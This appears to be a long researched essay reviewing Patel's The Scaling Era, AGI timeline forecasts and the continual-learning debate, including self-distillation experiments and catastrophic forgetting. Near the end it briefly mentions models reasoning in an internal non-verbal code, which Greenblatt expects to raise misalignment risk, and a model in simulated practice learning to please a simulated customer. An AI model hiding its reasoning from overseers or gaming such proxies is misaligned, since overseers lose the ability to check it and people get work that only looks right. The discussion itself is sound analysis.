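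The answers also come from different times. In the introduction, excerpted in *Will LLMs lead to an artificial general intelligence?*, Patel (2025) says he spent much of 2023 and 2024 talking to the people in the book. "Three years away" refers to a different date at the start of that period than at the end. The book's arrangement makes it hard to see whether forecasts changed when new models came out, which readers could have seen if the answers were ordered by date.

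The range also depends on whom Patel asked. After the book's cutoff, he interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in an episode whose opening segment is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". That would be around 2055, fifteen years past the latest date in the book. Besiroglu is one of the two researchers whose method probably produced the Skeptic's 10³⁵ FLOP.

Kaplan's estimate of the computation needed for AGI is hard to judge without its date. He thinks a training run for AGI would take 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ FLOP and that developers will get there by 2030, though he allows a 10 to 30% chance that he is "just kind of nuts". Arena's reviewer compares this with 10²⁵ for the largest current models and concludes that training compute must grow 100,000-fold. At four times a year that takes more than eight years, so someone starting in late 2025 wouldn't finish until 2034. But the Skeptic had put the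 biggest models of 2023 at around 10²⁶. Fourfold annual growth from that figure in 2023 reaches 10²⁹ in 2028 and 10³⁰ in 2030, as Kaplan predicts. His figure is also five or six orders of magnitude below the Skeptic's estimate for AGI, and close to the limit of what Villalobos and colleagues think the world's public text can support.

Some of the context was already missing before Patel and Leech started cutting the interviews for the book. Gwern writes that he and Patel rearranged some of the questions in his interview and removed padding before Patel published it. This is ordinary editing, and readers can look up the original transcripts on the podcast's website, except for the interviews with Kaplan and Cotra, which Patel released only in the book.

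### What reviewers made of it

Arena's reviewer admires the book as "an honest portrait of uncertainty" but is frustrated that Patel and Leech rarely say which guest is right. American Affairs values it as a primary source on people who are hard to observe from outside. In his Goodreads note on the book, Leech quotes *The New Yorker* praising Patel for "asking A.I. researchers detailed questions that no one else even knows to ask". He calls the subtitle's phrase "oral history" a "protective amulet", an admission of modesty.

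Leech also argues with the book's critics. *The Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer objected to Patel describing brains in bits and operations per second, and Leech replies that this objection would make computational neuroscience a fake field. *AI Policy Bulletin*'s reviewer said the book doesn't define its terms, and Leech points to its 140 definitions and to the reviewer's praise for the glossary. But several Goodreads readers also found the book hard to follow without some background, so the definitions evidently don't solve the problem for everyone.

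One reader, Mindaugas Mozūras, accuses the book of hype, citing Patel and Leech's claim that language models complete 50% of code characters at Google. Google reported that figure alongside an acceptance rate of 37%, and according to Leech, Mozūras takes this to mean that models wrote only about 18% of the code. Leech concedes that Google's wording is unclear but says the graph published with it supports 50%. Even if Leech is right, the figure is a share of the characters in new code, which is weak evidence of how much of an engineer's work the model did.

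The strongest objection to *The Scaling Era* is that it leaves out prominent skeptics. Stripe Press's page for the book promises the "first comprehensive and contemporary portrait" of the technology, but there is no interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers language models a dead end, or with the critic Gary Marcus. Most of the dissent comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. "This is a community talking to itself," the American Affairs reviewer writes. The same reviewer thinks the guests' views would be more uniform if they were merely hyping AI. Their varied answers are good evidence that they haven't agreed on what to say, but each of them could still be exaggerating.

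### How much the guests' word can show

Guests from the labs sometimes reveal things that nobody has published. Outsiders learned of Amodei's 2018 memo, for example, when he told Patel about it on the podcast. The memo shows that at least one senior researcher expected scaling to work before the scaling-law papers came out, which makes the belief in scaling look less like hindsight. But he disclosed it only after events had proved him right, and someone whose secret memo turned out wrong would have little reason to mention it.

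The guests say less about current work. Sebastian Gebski complained on Goodreads that they were so careful not to say too much that the book became dull. According to American Affairs, Patel gets people to think out loud because he avoids the controversies a news reporter would raise. Both could be true if guests speak freely about general ideas but stop when a question comes near unreleased results, which outsiders would most like to know about.

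Leech tells readers not to defer to lab leaders, who have strong incentives and have been wrong before, but he also says that one purpose of the book is to suggest "we should largely take these companies at their word". The second remark concerns what the companies are trying to do, which is to build a system that improves itself and then solves nearly everything else. A founder's word is good evidence of his aims, particularly when he is spending billions on them, but much weaker evidence of when he will succeed, because he can't see the future any better than anyone else and needs investors to believe in an early date.

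Leech applies this to Amodei, calling his forecast of a Nobel-level model within a year "frustratingly vague". Results on narrow tests can depend a lot on how much a company spends. Leech writes that OpenAI reportedly spent about $3 million running a model on around 1,000 ARC puzzles, and that someone told him one of its physics results cost about $250,000 in computation. His rule is to ask whether software can check the claim. Software can check mathematical proofs and code reasonably well, but almost nothing in the chapter on timelines, so readers have to wait until the predicted dates to judge those claims.

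Agreement among the guests is weaker evidence than their number suggests. All seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI, which Sutskever co-founded, so three of the four people on pages 23 to 27 had shared an employer. Patel belongs to the same circle. He has a stake in MatX, which American Affairs overlooks when it says that never having worked for a lab frees him from financial conflicts of interest. He also says that much of what he brings to the podcast comes from a group chat with a few people, including Bricken and Douglas, the two Anthropic researchers who joined him on launch day. "It's all regurgitation in one way or another," Bricken replied. When a guest confirms an idea Patel raises, the idea may have started with the guest's colleagues.

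By the summer of 2025, Patel considered his own experience more informative than this testimony. He told Bankless that he had interviewed people who thought AGI was two years away and people who thought it was twenty. When the host asked, he confirmed that he had learned more about the question from building AI tools for his own use than from the interviews.

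## First-hand use: the June 2025 case that missing on-the-job learning delays AGI

In a May 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel told the Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas that he had tried to get AI models to do his work. He said that nobody at his company had vetoed it and that the models just lacked a couple of abilities that people have. On 2 June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) turned this complaint into an argument about when AGI will arrive.

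### What Patel tried

Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the work that follows a recording. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, find clips worth posting on Twitter, and co-write essays with him one passage at a time. These jobs are short and self-contained, with language as both input and output, so he thinks language models should be best at them, but he rates the models "5/10" at these jobs.

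He calls that score impressive but complains that it doesn't go up. A model may start out better than the average person at a task, but the person improves by doing it every week, while the model's thousandth transcript is no better than its first.

Patel doesn't explain how he arrived at 5/10. He gives no scores for separate attempts, no list of the prompts he tried and no comparison with a new hire. These gaps hardly matter for part of his claim, because a model with frozen weights can't learn from any customer, however skilled. They matter more for whether a determined user can make up for the frozen weights with better instructions. Patel couldn't in a hundred hours of trying, but that is one person's experience with a handful of editorial tasks.

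### From a frozen model to a delay of years

Patel thinks workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. His video editors became extremely good by noticing what the audience responded to and what excited him, without anyone designing a training course for each part of their job.

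A user can't teach a model this way, because it can't take in the kind of general feedback a boss gives. The user can only rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of each session. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In his comparison, the teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. None of the pupils learns to play, however good the notes become.

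Patel thinks summaries have the same weakness. When Claude Code compressed a session, it lost the reason for an optimisation, even in software, where most of what matters is already text. He expects summaries to do worse in jobs that depend more on unwritten judgement. He also considers whether a smarter model could turn his feedback into practice problems and train itself on them, but he thinks this would be very hard and doubts that it would work for every kind of task. He sees no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models and concludes that it is unlikely within the next few years.

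The saxophone suits Patel's argument because playing it depends on breath and fingers, which are very hard to describe in words. Choosing a clip that people will want to share is similar, since a good editor may not be able to say why one clip works and another doesn't. The analogy is weaker for cleaning up a transcript, because many of the rules can be written down. Patel repeats it in a footnote to his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast to explain why models won't build up new skills by passing themselves notes.

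### If progress stopped today

The essay's economic claim is a reply to Bricken, who said in the interview that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies should still be able to automate white-collar work within five years, because the work is so valuable and the data on it is easy enough to collect. He added that this would be worth doing even if someone had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Douglas agreed that current algorithms were good enough, given the right data, and that the cost would be trivial next to the salaries. When Patel asked what data he meant, Douglas imagined pretraining on recordings of every office worker's screen. A model trained this way might be able to attempt long projects and learn from simple results, such as whether people like the website it built.

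Patel thinks less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it, because the person would learn his preferences. He expects that with more data, models will handle many subtasks fairly well but still be unable to work as employees.

Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, so their claims aren't exact opposites. A firm that automates half of everyone's tasks might dismiss half its staff, or keep them all and produce more. Patel doesn't derive the 25% or say how many years it covers. It is also only a ceiling, so a fifth of white-collar jobs could disappear without exceeding it. That would transform the economy a great deal, yet he opens the essay by denying that today's models would transform it far more than the internet did.

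They disagree mainly about whether a company can gather the necessary data before the model starts the job. Douglas's recordings would show a model how accountants in general work. They might not show how one firm's accounts department deals with a difficult supplier, and each firm would have thousands of such details. If much of a worker's value lies in these details, Patel is right that adding general data won't be enough. In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt shares Patel's doubts about large-scale automation without further progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks firms would redesign their work around what models can do, even if the models never fit into jobs designed for people.

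### Why solving it would matter so much

The same argument makes Patel very optimistic about the longer term. A person learns one job at a time, but copies of a model could do thousands of different jobs and combine what they learned. In his interview with Bricken and Douglas, he said that he was getting better at podcasting while they were getting better at AI research, and that a model doing all their jobs would improve at both. He calls the result a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, and thinks that such a model might in effect become a superintelligence quite quickly, even without further improvements to the algorithms. He agreed in the same interview that something like this would happen even if models were a thousand times less efficient at learning than people.

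Patel doesn't expect this to come as a surprise because he thinks labs will release incomplete versions first, a view he repeated in December.

Greenblatt points out that the explosion could be slower if learning from few examples takes a lot of computation. By his guesses about the brain and the next training runs, a single run would use more than 3,000 human lifetimes of computation. If a model could learn as well as the best people with the same computation per experience, that run would produce something vastly better than any human. So he argues that models will either still learn less efficiently than people or need far more computation per experience to match them. He expects that before labs solve this, they will fully automate AI research by building huge numbers of practice environments and by training a model once and then using it everywhere.

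### The 2032 date

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work. His test was whether an AI video editor would understand the job as well as a human one after six months. He didn't have a method in mind, but he thought seven years was long enough for someone to find one, since seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released GPT-1, the first model in its GPT series. That is a reason not to rule out 2032, but it doesn't show why 2032 is a better estimate than 2029 or 2036.

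He also thinks the chance of AGI arriving in any given year will fall sharply after 2030, because he expects that developers will no longer be able to quadruple their training computation every year. Progress will then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and he expects researchers to have already found the easy improvements, at least within deep learning. He calls his timelines "lognormal", meaning that the probability has a hump in the near future and a long tail. He also writes, "It's either this decade or bust", though he immediately softens "bust" to a lower probability per year.

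This makes his 2032 date sound later than it is. Suppose the yearly chance of solving on-the-job learning, given that nobody has solved it yet, stayed the same from June 2025. An even chance by the end of 2032 then requires about 9% a year, which gives a 40% chance by the end of 2030. If the yearly rate instead dropped by three-quarters after 2030, the chance by the end of 2030 would have to be about 47% to keep the same median. Patel made separate statements about AGI and on-the-job learning, but he says that solving on-the-job learning would bring at least a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. Together, these statements put him fairly close to guests who expected AGI within the decade.

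The falling odds may not apply to on-the-job learning, though. Patel thinks it's missing because nobody has found the right method, and more computation wouldn't necessarily lead to one. More computation would let researchers run more and bigger experiments, so a slowdown in computing growth would still delay on-the-job learning, but perhaps less than it would delay a technology that improves mainly with scale.

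Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, commented that his and Patel's forecasts "aren't that different". His median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and he gave an even chance of AI learning on the job by the end of that year. He thinks that once AI can code better than any human, research will speed up so much that an invention expected in 2032 will arrive that same year. In *AI 2027*, developers add a training run every week, then every day, on data that includes more and more real work, until AI finds a more elegant method.

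So Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research before it can learn on the job, while Patel's 2032 date assumes research continues at roughly its normal pace. By November 2026 Patel had accepted much of Kokotajlo's argument and expected superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast had also changed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while his opponent in the debate, Ege Erdil, expected full automation in 2040.

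### Whether one podcast's problems are everyone's

Matt Reardon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Patel of "thinking work you're personally close to is harder-than-average to automate". Mowshowitz also considers the podcast a misleading sample, but because he thinks Patel is a 99th-percentile performer whose work probably is harder to automate than most, while most white-collar hours go to much more routine work. But Patel chose his tasks because they looked easy, and cleaning up a transcript isn't the work that makes him unusual.

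Greenblatt, in his comment under Patel's essay, thinks that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, and that developers just hadn't turned this into an easy feature. Douglas had told Patel much the same thing in May. He suspected that a feedback loop built for the podcast would make the models "incredible" at whatever Patel wanted. But he also explained why he couldn't simply offer Patel such a loop. Douglas sometimes rejects code from Claude that is 90% right and copies out the part he wants, and a system that treated the rejection as a failure would learn the wrong lesson. He expected on-the-job learning to begin within a year or two.

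Greenblatt also doubts that a failure to learn is the main obstacle in most jobs. In mid-2025, models working alone on software couldn't match what a person could do in three hours. He thinks this was typically because they were bad at acting on their own or became confused, problems that arise long before a failure to improve over months would matter. He thinks developers weren't working harder on learning from use because there were easier improvements to make elsewhere. Yet his median for "things going crazy" was also roughly 2032, so if he is right, Patel's date was reasonable even though his main reason for it was wrong.

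Mowshowitz goes through the essay point by point and calls much of it a "Skill Issue", gamers' slang for blaming a tool you haven't learned to use. His best example comes from Patel's own account, in which one rewritten paragraph was enough to make the model's next suggestions useful. Patel could therefore collect a set of his rewrites and give them to the model at the start of every session, which would probably make each session useful much sooner. He would still have to keep choosing the examples, and the tenth session would be no better than the second unless he had found better ones in between. These limits matter little for a writing style, but they would matter much more for everything an editor learns in six months, most of which nobody has written down.

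Mowshowitz suggests protecting the optimisation with a code comment that gives the reason for it, which Claude would see before removing anything. He admits he doesn't know yet whether this works. Comments would only cover things that someone has noticed are worth recording, but human programmers also leave them for this purpose.

He isn't convinced by the saxophone example either, because a teacher of models can provide millions of tokens of notes, give the pupil tools, and repeat the lesson as often as necessary with the pupil in the same state of mind. He also says that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. Repeating the lesson helps the teacher find better notes, but the pupil still never improves. The robot is a better reply to Patel, because a program can store a skill outside the model's weights and anyone can run it again.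 Writing such a program works when somebody can specify what good playing is, which is easier for hitting the right notes than for pleasing an audience.

Mowshowitz also thinks Patel compares unequal investments in people and AI. Many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four of residency. By this standard, Patel's hundred hours is very little. A full-time editor would work about 1,000 hours in his six months. But the employer wouldn't put in most of those hours, because the editor would learn while producing videos, whereas Patel had to put in all hundred himself. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of that learning done on the job, but this is only a model's guess. He would bet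 against both of Patel's dates, expecting AI that learns on the job before 2032 and an AI tax preparer before 2028.

On Daniel Miessler's website, *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* makes the same argument more bluntly, claiming that the limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. That claim is hard to test because any failure can be blamed on the user's lack of skill. A demonstration would settle it, such as a tool that a skilled user had kept improving for six months without a new underlying model. Mowshowitz doesn't offer one, but he says he could work it out with a team.

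Others supported Patel. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Herbie Bradley said most researchers he knows think continual learning is a big problem to solve before AGI, and Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel on the podcast months later. Transformer contrasts this with Dario Amodei's statement in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence on the question. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the limitation might last until somebody found a trick to remove it, as had happened when developers used RL to teach models to reason.

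The editorial problems have lasted. In November 2026, Patel told Max Farrens that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". The same month, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* described AIs as still "remarkably bad" at writing. By then users had almost 18 months of new models and techniques, so inexperience alone doesn't explain Patel's failures. The cause could still be the models' poor taste or weak video skills, which better pretraining might fix without any learning on the job.

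### Do AI tools get better with use inside firms?

Patel says big companies aren't using models to transform their work because the models aren't capable enough, not because management is stodgy. Studies inside firms could in principle test this. If he is right, a company should gain little from using the same tool for longer or reorganising around it.

The gains in field studies are mostly modest. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reviews several, including a trial with more than 6,000 workers in 60 organisations, in which people with Microsoft's Copilot tools finished documents 12% faster. In a related study, regular users spent 31% less time on email each week, but the time spent on collaborative work such as meetings did not change significantly over six months. In Denmark, workers in eleven occupations reported in 2024 that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working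 hours.

Patel's argument would predict something like this, because a tool that can't learn how a team works is more useful for writing an email than for replacing a meeting. But meetings also depend on colleagues who haven't changed how they work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, favours this second kind of explanation. The largest gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came after firms had reorganised production, which could take decades because they had to redesign their plants. The current effects of AI may therefore understate what today's models can do. A software engineer commenting on Mowshowitz's reply also suspected that inertia was why so little had changed. He said that models struggle with his hardest problems, but that many companies mostly need simple reports and database work.

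When researchers do discuss learning, they usually mean learning by users. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, lists users' learning curve among five human and organisational factors that affect the gains. If a team gets more out of its AI in month six than in month one, its members may have become better at prompting, or the developer may have released a better model.

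Most short experiments can't separate these explanations. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators who set the rules for signing in to company systems finished their tasks 43% faster with a specialised AI agent and were just as accurate. The researchers ran the test in a simulated environment and didn't measure long-term learning. The result is good evidence that a tool can be very useful from the first day, which Patel doesn't deny.

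Every, a media company whose staff all use coding agents in their daily work, is far from stodgy. In Every's *Transcript*, a speaker from the company says there seems to be more human work than ever, and that the company has grown from four people to around 30 since the time of GPT-3. That fits Patel's view that AI can do many subtasks without replacing employees. But a successful young company could also grow this way if AI made each employee more productive and there was plenty of demand for what they made.

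A direct test would give two groups of workers the same model for six months. One group's tool would keep its notes, examples and custom programs throughout, while researchers would reset the other group's tool every week. New workers would then try both tools, so that the original users' experience couldn't affect the result. If the tool with six months of material did no better, Patel would have much stronger evidence than his hundred hours of use. If it did much better, Mowshowitz would be right that people can achieve a lot with frozen weights.

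## Experiments on methods: how a model might learn on the job

Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark from UC Berkeley, is a small automated version of such a test. Most benchmarks consist of unrelated tasks, so they measure a model's first attempt but not its improvement with practice. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes agents that send a series of queries to a database they have never seen. An agent that learns should explore less for the tenth query than for the first. The database's structure also changes, and the agent then has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date. Asawa discusses agents that manage their memory badly and agents that fail to adapt, and he wants to add longer tasks and methods that change the weights.

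### Notes and summaries

Most commercial agents today learn by saving notes, and the software around the model selects the ones that look relevant to a later session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that compacted summaries serve the same purpose.

Sometimes the software picks a note that has nothing to do with the request. Pathways AI gives the example of Claude ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up any note at the start of its context window, while Claude is better at ignoring irrelevant ones. The essay predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use their notes better and developers can train for it.

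Better note-taking may not help with knowledge that nobody can put into words. Pathways AI cites a long literature on tacit knowledge, in which researchers interviewed experts systematically but couldn't reliably get most of it into text. Patel was still making the same point with his saxophone example in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. The interview studies are only indirect evidence, though, because an interviewer gets what an expert remembers and can explain, while a model could review a complete record of its own mistakes.

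### If six months of work fit in the context window

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised the strongest objection to his own view. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, the model would have it without any change to its weights. Context windows have already grown dramatically, and Patel's imagined opponent asks why they shouldn't become arbitrarily long within a couple of years. The opponent adds that the amount of data needed for training hardly matters, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

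Suppose an office worker reads for three hours a day at 250 words a minute and listens to colleagues for one hour at 150 words a minute. That is 54,000 words a day, or about 72,000 tokens if three words make four tokens. Over six months, or 130 working days, the total is about 9.4 million tokens. In August 2026 Pathways AI used 1 million tokens as its measure of what a model can take in, so the worker's record would fill more than nine context windows of that size. The record for Patel's video editor would be far longer, since video uses up context much faster than text.

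Memory is one problem. At the cache size Patel gives for Llama 3 70B, 9.4 million tokens would take up about 3 terabytes, more than 20 times as much as the model's weights. Because the cache keeps growing, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) conclude in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that models will have to move what they learn into the weights. Both authors work at Baseten, which hosts models for other companies.

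Price is another obstacle. Suppose a provider offered a window this long and charged $5 per million tokens for new text and a tenth of that for text already in the cache. These are assumed round figures, and prices differ widely between models. Loading the six months would cost only $47. But an agent has to process its whole window again at every step, such as opening a file, and each step would cost $4.70. At 200 steps per working day, the bill would be $940 a day, or about $245,000 a year, not counting the charge for text the model writes.

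The boss's direct feedback is much smaller. At 500 words a day, it comes to about 87,000 tokens in six months, which fits easily in a context window and would cost less than $9 a day to keep there. So the objection already holds for whatever a boss has written down. It is much weaker for the rest of the record, unless most of that is repetition that a summary could drop.

In July 2025 Patel thought context windows wouldn't grow far enough because of the computation required, according to TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). In a standard transformer, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so reading twice as much text takes about four times the work. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would take 250,000 times the work, which he considered implausible without a new architecture. But the office worker's 9.4 million tokens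 would take only about 88 times as much work as 1 million, and newer designs avoid some of that work.

By June 2026 Patel's reply was less about cost and more about his doubt that a model trained on short tasks will cope with very long ones. He quotes Amodei's remark on the podcast that models may get worse when developers train them on short contexts and serve them with long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this, and that Amodei may only have meant that developers should train on longer contexts, which would be expensive but wouldn't need a new method.

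Patel also argues that even if a model became as capable as Einstein within its context window, what it learned would be lost unless it was stored in the weights. He estimates that labs use 30 to 50% of their computation to serve users, and that almost none of this improves the model, although users reveal how real organisations work and where the model makes mistakes. A single cache can't keep growing to hold lessons from millions of people. He thinks compression also helps people to generalise, and points out that the few who can recall random tables of numbers years later have a memory like the one models have in context.

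This is a good argument for pooling lessons across users, but it doesn't answer the objection for a single employer. With a long enough context window, a firm could keep its own record in a session that never ended, and nothing would be lost. But in a discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the post's author says that in-context learning can only find explanations the model can already represent, however long the context. Nobody has shown how often a job requires ideas beyond what the model can represent, though a new accountant probably needs very few.

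Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects Patel's framing. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he says that today's models are already AGI and that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't resist. He thinks someone will eventually solve it, but expects the result to be a new type of AI rather than a refinement of the language models companies host now. A reader commenting on Interconnects points out that what Lambert calls memory is close to in-context learning, while Patel means lasting changes to the model.

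Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "AGI" means. If AGI is already here, it doesn't require a model that can learn a job, and Patel's question about when AI can replace an editor is still open. Lambert could be right that models will keep becoming much more useful with frozen weights, but that would count against Patel's forecast only if they became able to do whole jobs.

### Catastrophic forgetting

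The main technical obstacle to updating weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, and gradient descent changes those weights to reduce the loss on the current examples. Unless those examples include some old ones, the loss doesn't measure the damage to old skills. A model trained for a week only on one firm's invoices might get worse at chemistry.

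Developers can prevent much of this by training on old and new data together. But retraining from scratch is very expensive and getting more expensive, as noted in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, so a developer can't do it every time a customer rewrites a paragraph.

Richard Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed discuss Oak Lab, the company they founded to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton's cure uses the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. Researchers designed it mainly for a related problem, the loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes bad at learning anything after long training. They tested it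 on networks far smaller than current language models, so Sutton's confidence goes well beyond the evidence.

Stephanie Chan is studying whether in-context learning can reduce forgetting. Chan's hypothesis, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, is that a model can change its weights in a more targeted way if it can tell from context what task it is doing. If that works, better context would make weight updates safer, and the two methods would compete less than Patel's debate with his imagined opponent suggests. Andrew Lampinen, in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, thinks the field has concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems, though he agrees that people are still better than AI at continual learning.

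### On-policy self-distillation

Patel's June 2026 essay proposes two ways to get lessons back into a model's weights, on-policy self-distillation and "dreaming". Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this works because a model can sometimes judge text better than it could have written it.

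Patel's essay-writing shows how this might work. The student drafts a paragraph without help. The teacher, which has Patel's rewrite in its context, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the draft. Training then makes the student more likely to write the tokens the teacher rates as likely and less likely to write the rest. If it works, the student later writes in Patel's style without an example in its context. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes.

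Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for every token:

reward = log (teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the teacher gives it 2.5%, the reward is −2 bits. Patel complained that in RL a two-hour attempt may produce only a single number, whereas this method produces one for every token. It also doesn't require anyone to write a program that scores the result.

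Shenfeld and colleagues first checked that the teacher was good enough to copy. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small public model, solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% with an expert demonstration in its context. The teacher's probability distribution also stayed fairly close to the original model's, at a distance of 0.68 nats. The distance was 1.26 nats for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, the usual method of training directly on the expert's text. A smaller change should do less damage to other skills.

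Their next experiment compares knowledge stored in a model's weights with knowledge supplied in its context. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles, about 200,000 tokens in total, on natural disasters in 2025, which the model knew nothing about. With the right article in its context, the model got every detail correct on 91% of the questions. After self-distillation, it scored 89% without an article. Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 80%, and training on the articles alone reached 9%. On questions that depended on the facts without naming them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the self-distilled model scored 98% and the fine-tuned one 80%.

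This is probably the best published evidence that a model can move what it learns in context into its weights with little loss. The researchers then taught one model to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one skill after another. The model lost each skill when it began the next with ordinary fine-tuning, but kept all three with self-distillation.

Self-distillation also has limits that matter for Patel's purposes. It needs a model that is good at in-context learning. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion one did four points better and a 14-billion one seven points better. That is encouraging for much larger models, though the researchers didn't test any. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student also picked up odd habits from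 the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations from experts. A model on the job would mostly have ordinary user conversations, and they leave learning from those to future work.

In *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (2026), Jonas Hübotter, who worked on the method, goes further and presents it as a way to learn continually from "arbitrary data". He also describes a tool that works like Claude Code but updates the model's weights. The tool had more than 3,000 stars on GitHub, which indicates interest but not how well it learns. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, recent research suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume.

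Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that the same kind of training can go badly wrong. They tested a method called SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages, whereas Shenfeld's teacher sees a demonstration (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026, explains the difference). They trained one model with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after the other, and for comparison trained another with GRPO, a standard RL method that scores several attempts at a question against each other.

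SDPO learned faster. After the first stage, it had raised the model's mathematics score from 33% to 56%, while GRPO had raised it to 45%. But after all four stages, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34%, and its tool use score was below 10%. The GRPO model learned less at each stage but ended up better than the original model in every category.

The forgetting was worst on skills partly similar to the one being trained, while very similar and very different skills mostly improved. After SDPO training in mathematics, for example, the model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 63% to 59%. Wang and colleagues suggest that partly similar skills are close enough for the training to disturb them but too different to benefit from it. If this happens on the job, a model that learns to do a firm's accounts might get worse at related work such as tax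 planning.

Wang and colleagues trace the worst failures to a teacher that changes too fast. The student copies the teacher's mistakes, the teacher absorbs the student's weights, and the mistakes build up. When the teacher took on 5% of the student's latest weights at every step, the model's average over five tests ended at 65%, below the 67% it had before training. When they updated the teacher by an equivalent amount every ten steps instead, the average was 72%. In four-stage training, the version with the fast-changing teacher collapsed in the third stage and stayed near zero.

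The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of teacher, so both results can be right. Shenfeld's teachers had a correct answer to work from. Wang and colleagues also found that distilling a model's reasoning as well as its answers helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short, and hurt in mathematics and science, where it is long and full of detours. Neither group tested more than four lessons, but an employee learns hundreds of small ones in six months, so forgetting that was too small to notice in these experiments could become serious on the job.

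Greenblatt argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that models differ from people only in degree, because they judge their own attempts less reliably and learn less from each one. Self-distillation supports his view, since it helps models learn more from each attempt. The model that collapsed with a fast-changing teacher was learning from its own unreliable judgement, which shows how much that weakness still matters. Greenblatt also thinks it very plausible that the better route will build on in-context learning, perhaps with models that think in an internal code instead of words, though he expects this to greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

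### Dreaming

Patel's other proposal, dreaming, is for models to rehearse skills in simulated environments. A model that had handled a complaint badly during the day might practise overnight on a thousand simulated customers and update its weights on the attempts that went well. In June 2025, Patel had doubted that a similar method, in which models make their own practice problems, would work.

Practice in simulation makes up for low sample efficiency, because a model can make as many attempts as its owner will pay for. But the simulation may leave out whatever made the real task difficult. A copy of a website can be nearly perfect, and coding models are getting better at building them. A simulated customer is another language model predicting how customers behave, and the practising model may learn what works on that model rather than on real customers. Patel says in the same essay that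 nobody can simply recreate a court case or an election inside a data centre, and this limits dreaming too.

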